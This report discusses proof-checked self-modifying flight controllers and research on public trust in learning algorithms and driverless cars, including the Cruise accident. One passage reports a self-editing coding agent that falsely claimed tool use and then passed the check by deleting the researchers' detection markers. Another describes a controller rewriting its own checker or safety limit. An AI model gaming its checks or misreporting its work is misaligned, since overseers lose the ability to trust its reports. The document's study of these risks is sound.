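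Jürgen Schmidhuber described an ideal form of this scheme, the Gödel machine, in 2003. One part of the machine acts in the world while another searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own program, its environment, and a utility function $u$ that scores outcomes. It rewrites itself only when it has proved that

$$u(\text{make this change now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

The right-hand side includes any better change that the search might find later. Schmidhuber could therefore show that each rewrite is the best available choice according to the axioms and the utility function, rather than a small improvement that blocks a larger one. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

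A Gödel machine maximises utility, so it is safe only if the utility function gives enough weight to accidents and the axioms describe the aircraft correctly. Nobody has built a full one, mainly because it is hard to prove that a change will be useful in a realistic environment. Proving that a new program stays within fixed limits is easier, and is sometimes feasible for small controllers.

### Why a checker must refuse some safe changes

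No procedure can correctly judge the safety of every program, as the earlier argument from the halting problem showed. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that the same is true of any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. A checker that always gives an answer and never accepts an unsafe program must therefore reject some safe ones.

In any given reliable proof system, some safe programs have no proof of safety, so unlimited time would not solve the problem. If every safe program had a proof, an engineer could search for it while simulating the program on every possible input in turn. Eventually the search would find a proof or the simulation would reveal a violation, which would settle the question for every program. Rice's theorem rules out any such procedure.

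Flight computers have limited memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But even one kilobyte has $2^{8192}$ possible states, too many for a checker to examine one by one. Practical checkers also reject many changes that a better method could prove safe. For example, a checker limited to interval arithmetic would reject the earlier two-neuron network, even though the network's output never exceeds the limit of 0.6.

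If the current controller is still safe, refusing a safe change sacrifices only performance. After ice or damage, the current controller may no longer be safe. If the checker then refuses every useful repair, the aircraft is left with a controller that can no longer fly it, so the scheme still needs a backup.

### If the checker can change

The argument for proof-checked changes fails if a controller can freely rewrite its checker, since the new checker might accept anything. One remedy is to let the old checker approve its replacement, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits this, because a consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The old checker therefore cannot generally prove that a new one using the same proof system will accept only true statements. It can prove this for a weaker system, but after many replacements the checker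 might be too weak to approve useful changes. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem for self-modifying AI and called it the Löbian obstacle, after Löb's theorem, a related result.

The obstacle doesn't prevent every replacement of the checker. If a new checker is a faster version of the old one, it is enough to prove that it accepts nothing the old one would reject. For an aircraft, it would be simpler to keep the checker in memory that the controller cannot alter, and to let only engineers replace it. The safety rule needs the same protection. If a controller could lower its altitude floor from 500 metres to 50, the checker would go on accepting valid proofs of the wrong property.

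### AI agents that write code

AI systems already write and revise code for robots. In Eureka, which Ma and colleagues presented in 2023, a language model writes the reward function for training a simulated robot and revises it based on the results. Eureka's reward functions did better than ones written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks. The revisions happen during development, so engineers can still freeze and examine the resulting controller before anyone uses it.

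The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues built in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own program. It tests its changes instead of proving them useful. Its score on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to get it to stop falsely reporting that it had used its software tools. One version scored perfectly by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false reports. The agent controlled no machinery, but a self-modifying controller that could alter its own tests would present the same problem.

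Language models can also help write the proofs, which have taken the most work. Researchers spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel with roughly 8,700 lines of code. If AI makes such proofs much easier to produce, a fixed checker could check them, and no one would have to trust the AI that wrote them. People would still have to get the safety rule and the aircraft model right. Regulators may also want a person involved, since EASA's proposal excludes AI verification tools that lack independent human checks, according to 120magl.

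## How the public judges machines that learn

Even if a regulator approves a controller that changes in service, people may refuse to ride in the machine it controls. They might object to the learning itself, or to things that tend to come with it: novelty, decisions nobody can explain, the absence of a person who can take over, and doubt about who is to blame. Most experiments that separate these causes concern forecasts and advice, where people usually like an algorithm better if it learns. The evidence on machines that can kill comes mainly from driverless cars.

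### Reactions to an algorithm's mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people. The task was to forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some watched the model make forecasts, some made their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither.

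People's average error was 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in forecasts about the students and 90 to 97 percent larger in forecasts about the states. Yet participants who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Most of those who had seen both sets of forecasts did not choose the model, although 83 percent of them had seen the model do better.

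This effect varied in size. Among people who had seen both sets of forecasts and people who had never seen the model's, the correlation between seeing the model's forecasts and rejecting the model was about 0.38 in the first experiment. It was only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline experiments, where the model's advantage was greatest.

Seeing errors lowered people's confidence in the model more than their confidence in themselves. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. People may have lost confidence partly because they expected too much. In the largest experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it placed six.

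Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They were right about this particular model, which was fixed and so could not do either.

Later work does not support the claim that people generally dislike algorithms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and found no systematic preference for answers from humans. People can also be too forgiving of a machine's mistakes. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, and half of them saw it navigate badly. When smoke then filled the corridor in a staged emergency, all 26 followed the robot.

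### Evidence that an algorithm learns

If people abandon algorithms because they think a flawed one will stay flawed, evidence of learning should help. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested this with 452 people who forecast the number of calls to a call centre. Each participant made a forecast, saw an advisor's forecast, and could then revise their own. The weight they gave the advice was

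$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{revised forecast} - \text{first forecast}}{\text{advice} - \text{first forecast}}$$

The researchers described the advisor as either an industry expert or prediction software. Some participants had watched the advisor make eight forecasts beforehand. A participant who first guessed 5,000 calls, was advised 6,000 and settled on 5,750 gave the advice a weight of 75 percent.

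| What participants had seen | Weight on the expert | Weight on the software |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier forecasts | 58 percent | 75 percent |
| Eight forecasts with no steady improvement | 64 percent | 40 percent |
| Eight forecasts that steadily improved | 55 percent | 64 percent |

Software lost nearly half its influence when participants watched it perform without improving, but most of that loss disappeared when they watched it improve. The improving software was less accurate overall, with an average error of 6.3 percent against 5.5 percent for the software that did not improve. But its error fell from 12 percent in the first round to 4.5 percent in the eighth, and it was the more accurate of the two in rounds five to seven. Participants may therefore have been responding to recent accuracy as much as to learning.

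Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, told people about an algorithm's learning instead of letting them watch it. In one of their seven preregistered experiments, 300 people chose between a psychologist and an algorithm to assess someone's personality. When participants knew nothing about the algorithm's record, 27 percent chose it. The figure rose to 51 percent when they were told it was right 80 percent of the time, and to 66 percent when they were also told it had improved from 60 to 80 percent over a year, so the record made more difference than the improvement.

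The effect was smaller when the algorithm was worse and improved more slowly. In one experiment, 800 people rated their preference between an art curator and an algorithm on a scale from 0 (curator) to 100 (algorithm). Evidence that the algorithm's success rate had risen from 55 to 65 percent moved the average preference from 41 to 48, still slightly in the curator's favor. Reich and colleagues found no difference when they raised the stakes, but the high stakes were a one-in-ten chance of receiving a poster.

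*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments with 1,167 people, in which attaching a "learning" label to an algorithm made people use it more for financial and healthcare tasks. Similarly, in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) found in experiments with 905 people that the preference for humans over AI shrank when both improved over time. This held for tattoo design, law, logistics and sales.

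People therefore seem to welcome learning because it changes the system, which is also why certifiers resist it. But whenever these experiments showed or described learning, the algorithm improved, whereas the FAA worries about controllers that get worse. A passenger who hears that an autopilot learns probably imagines the average change, while a certifier has to consider the worst one. Nobody in these experiments saw an algorithm that usually improved but occasionally got much worse.

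People may trust a learning controller too much if they judge it from everyday experience. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*, a preprint on five preregistered experiments with 1,351 people, found that experienced participants favoured whichever advisor was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. Suppose one altimeter is always wrong by 5 feet, while another is wrong by 4 feet on nine readings out of ten and by 50 feet on the tenth. The second is better 90 percent of the time, but its average error is 8.6 feet. A controller that fails rarely but catastrophically has the same pattern of errors.

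### Novelty

Using an algorithm is often the unusual choice, so some apparent dislike of algorithms may be dislike of the unusual. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, separated these two dislikes in experiments with 1,199 people. In the first, participants read about a college that screened applications. Some read that human admissions officers had done the screening there for ten years and did it at about 85 percent of colleges, while others read the same about an algorithm. Participants then learned that either a human or an algorithm had missed 16 of 30 students who would fail to graduate, and recommended which method the state should use in future.

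| Usual method | Still recommended humans after a human's errors | Still recommended algorithms after an algorithm's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 55 percent | 11 percent |
| Algorithms | 18 percent | 19 percent |

When algorithms were the usual method, the bias against them disappeared from people's recommendations, but participants still rated the algorithm's mistakes as more serious and worrying than the human's. The gap was 0.31 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.78 when humans were the usual method. A second experiment, on testing loudspeakers, found a similar reduction.

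The experiments were not preregistered. The description of the usual method also combined long use, wide use and the difficulty of replacing it, so any of these could have produced the effect. The results do fit the history of lifts and autopilots, which people accepted after long familiarity. But passengers might regard a controller that keeps changing as established after ten years, even if the version in control is two weeks old.

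### A person who can take over

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output, even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst and his colleagues, tested this with forecasting models. In one experiment, 47 percent of people chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts, compared with 68 percent when they could move each forecast by up to two percentiles. Such a small adjustment can barely change the result, so the feeling of having some control probably mattered more than the adjustment's effect on accuracy.

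Aviation professionals also want to keep control. In *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, Berlenga (2025) reports an EASA survey of 231 of them, which closed in January 2024. They rated their comfort with, trust in and acceptance of eight imagined uses of AI from 1 to 7, and the overall average was 4.4. The midpoint of that scale is 4, not 3.5 as Berlenga assumes, so the average is barely above neutral. EASA (2025) announced the 4.4 as an acceptance rating, although it combines all three measures.

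In one scenario, an AI system trained on earlier flights monitors a landing and automatically starts a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the approach and climbs away. The pilot can override it. Of those who answered, 59 percent had at least some trust that the system would be as safe as manual flying, but 50 percent would accept it and 34 percent would not. Among those who would not, the most common request was for human oversight, and many worried about accountability.

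The least popular scenario was AI replacing the respondent's role in air traffic control, with an average comfort rating of 3.6. Respondents expected to lose the skills they would need if the system failed. A person kept on board to take over may be unable to do so after years without practice, so their presence may reassure passengers more than it protects them.

Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74 percent) rejected at least one scenario, although the survey's summary gives the figure as two thirds. The respondents were self-selected and about three-quarters of them worked directly with AI, so they may not represent the profession. The go-around system had finished its training, so the answers are weak evidence of how respondents would judge controllers that learn in service. EASA planned a second survey, of the general public.

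### Blame

In the EASA survey, 34 percent of respondents said the organisation that deploys an AI system should be responsible for it when it works alongside a person, and 13 percent said the person using it should be. When asked about accountability, 39 percent named the organisation and 6 percent the user. Eding Yi, writing in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), gives a reason not to hold the user responsible: someone can be formally responsible for an aircraft without the time, information or technical means to control what it does.

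In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge crashes of cars in which a human and a machine shared control. People mostly blamed whichever one had made a mistake, but blamed the human more when both had. Manufacturers might therefore escape some criticism as long as a person shares control, which gives them an awkward incentive to keep one.

People can blame the maker of a driverless car even for crashes that others cause. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported three experiments, with about 5,000 participants in total, on crashes in which a driverless car was not at fault. Participants held the car's maker more liable than they held a human driver, or the maker of an ordinary car, in the same position. The driverless car drew their attention, so they more readily imagined how it could have avoided the crash.

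None of these experiments varied whether the car had changed itself since leaving the factory. If such a car crashed, the developer could blame the data it learned from in service, and the operator could blame the learning rule. A log of every change to the controller would help investigators settle the dispute, but it might not affect whom the public blames in the first days after a crash.

### How much safer a driverless car must be

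People demand more safety from a machine than from a human driver. In 2019 Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged self-driving cars and others judged human-driven ones. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the risks that equal shares of people accepted. To be tolerable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents found the risk broadly acceptable only when it fell to about one hundredth of the current traffic risk.

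Waymo's published rate of injury crashes is about 5.6 times lower than its human benchmark. If the ratios from Liu's survey apply to injuries, Waymo would meet the first standard but fall far short of the second.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan looked for the causes of these demands in three preregistered studies with 4,566 people, published in 2021. They found two, algorithm aversion and most people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who believes they are safer than 80 percent of drivers will regard a car with an average driver's safety record as a step down, even though it would be safer than about half of all drivers. The researchers tried to correct both biases and found them hard to shift.

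Some high safety demands are reasonable despite the biases. Drivers can reduce their own risk by staying sober and slowing down in rain, which a passenger in a driverless car cannot do. A fault in shared software can also affect thousands of cars on the same day, while one bad driver endangers only the people nearby. But strict demands also delay safety gains. If cars twice as safe as human drivers took over a tenth of the driving in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, they would prevent about 2,000 of those deaths annually. A regulator that waited for cars five times as safe would forgo that benefit during the wait.

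### People who have ridden in a driverless car

Surveys find that people who have used driverless taxis are much more confident in the technology than people who haven't. The market researcher J.D. Power found that 76 percent of US riders were confident in fully self-driving technology, compared with 20 percent of people who had never ridden in a driverless taxi. Much of that gap could be selection, because people who are nervous about driverless taxis are less likely to book one.

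Studies that question the same people twice avoid this problem. In 2018 Zhigang Xu and colleagues gave 300 Chinese students a ride in an automated car on a test track, and their trust rose afterwards. The students were young, and a researcher was in the car, so the result may not apply to an older passenger alone in traffic.

In San Francisco, where driverless taxis are common, voter support for them rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025, according to polls by GrowSF, a political group that favours them. Nationally, the share of US drivers who told the motoring organisation AAA that they would trust a self-driving car stayed low, at 9 percent in 2024 and 13 percent in 2025. San Franciscans' daily exposure to the cars may explain the rise in support there, but so may the departure of one company and the expansion of a more careful one.

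A good ride is weak evidence that a self-driving car is safe. By the rule of three, a hundred uneventful trips show only that serious failures probably occur on fewer than about one trip in 33. Passengers can learn from experience that the cars don't drive erratically, but not whether they are safer than human drivers.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but also hit her. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

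Cruise staff met regulators the next day. They played a video of the accident but did not point out the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it. Cruise later hired a law firm, which found that more than 100 employees had already known about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators more than a plan to deceive them.

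California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 of them to correct how they responded after a crash. Its chief executive resigned in November. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

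In a partly comparable case on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. The child had minor injuries. The company called the emergency services and reported the accident to NHTSA, which opened an investigation, and Waymo's cars kept running.

The companies acted very differently, but the injuries and the cars' behaviour also differed greatly, so the comparison cannot show how much the concealment harmed Cruise. The timing in California suggests that it mattered, since Cruise's cars kept their permits for three weeks after the accident and lost them once officials knew about the dragging. But openness doesn't guarantee leniency, since California later barred Waymo from its freeways without any reported collision.

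National opinion changed little after the Cruise accident. In AAA's surveys, the share of US drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 55 percent in early 2022 to 68 percent in early 2023, before the accident, then fell to 66 percent in early 2024 and 61 percent in early 2025. By contrast, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the share rose from 63 to 73 percent within months. Cruise therefore seems to have collapsed mainly because it lost the confidence of regulators and investors, which its conduct had directly damaged.

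### Explanations, labels and disclosure

Explanations can repair trust after an unwelcome result. In 2016 René Kizilcec studied 103 students on an online course where an algorithm adjusted the marks that students gave each other. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they were told how it worked. When the explanation added detailed figures, the benefit disappeared. Opacity therefore contributes to distrust, but providing full technical detail does not remove it.

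In a small study in 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that explanations with no real information produced about as much trust as genuine ones. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. If explanations had this effect on pilots, pilots would rely on the system more, but that reliance would be no safer.

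Labels can also raise trust without showing how accurate a system is. In one of the experiments by Reich and colleagues, 200 people chose whether they or an algorithm would judge the quality of a picture. When the researchers called it an "algorithm", 44 percent chose it, and when they called it a "machine learning algorithm", 67 percent did. Neither group had any information about its accuracy. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues reported in 2023 that certification labels also raised trust and willingness to use AI, in a survey of 302 people that covered both minor and serious decisions. The survey did not test whether the systems deserved the labels.

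In 2023, EASA listed public confidence in AI-enabled aviation products among its unsolved problems. A certificate can help only if the regulator withholds it from unsafe systems, which did not happen with the 737 MAX, and passengers cannot check whether the regulator has done so.

Telling people when a system is likely to be wrong seems more likely to raise trust only where it is deserved. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy showed people an AI's predictions of strangers' incomes, in some cases with the AI's confidence in each one. People who saw the confidence figures followed predictions more when confidence was high and less when it was low. Explanations of individual predictions had no such effect. The confidence figures did not make the final decisions more accurate, partly because people and the AI tended to get the same cases wrong. Such figures also help only if they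 are correct, and a trained network can assign high confidence to its output for an input unlike anything in its training data.

Disclosing mistakes can make people trust the better option less, as it did in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. A company that publishes its controller's failures may therefore lose customers to a more dangerous alternative, at least at first. Regulators can reduce that risk by requiring every company to report failures in the same way, so that the most open company doesn't look like the least safe.
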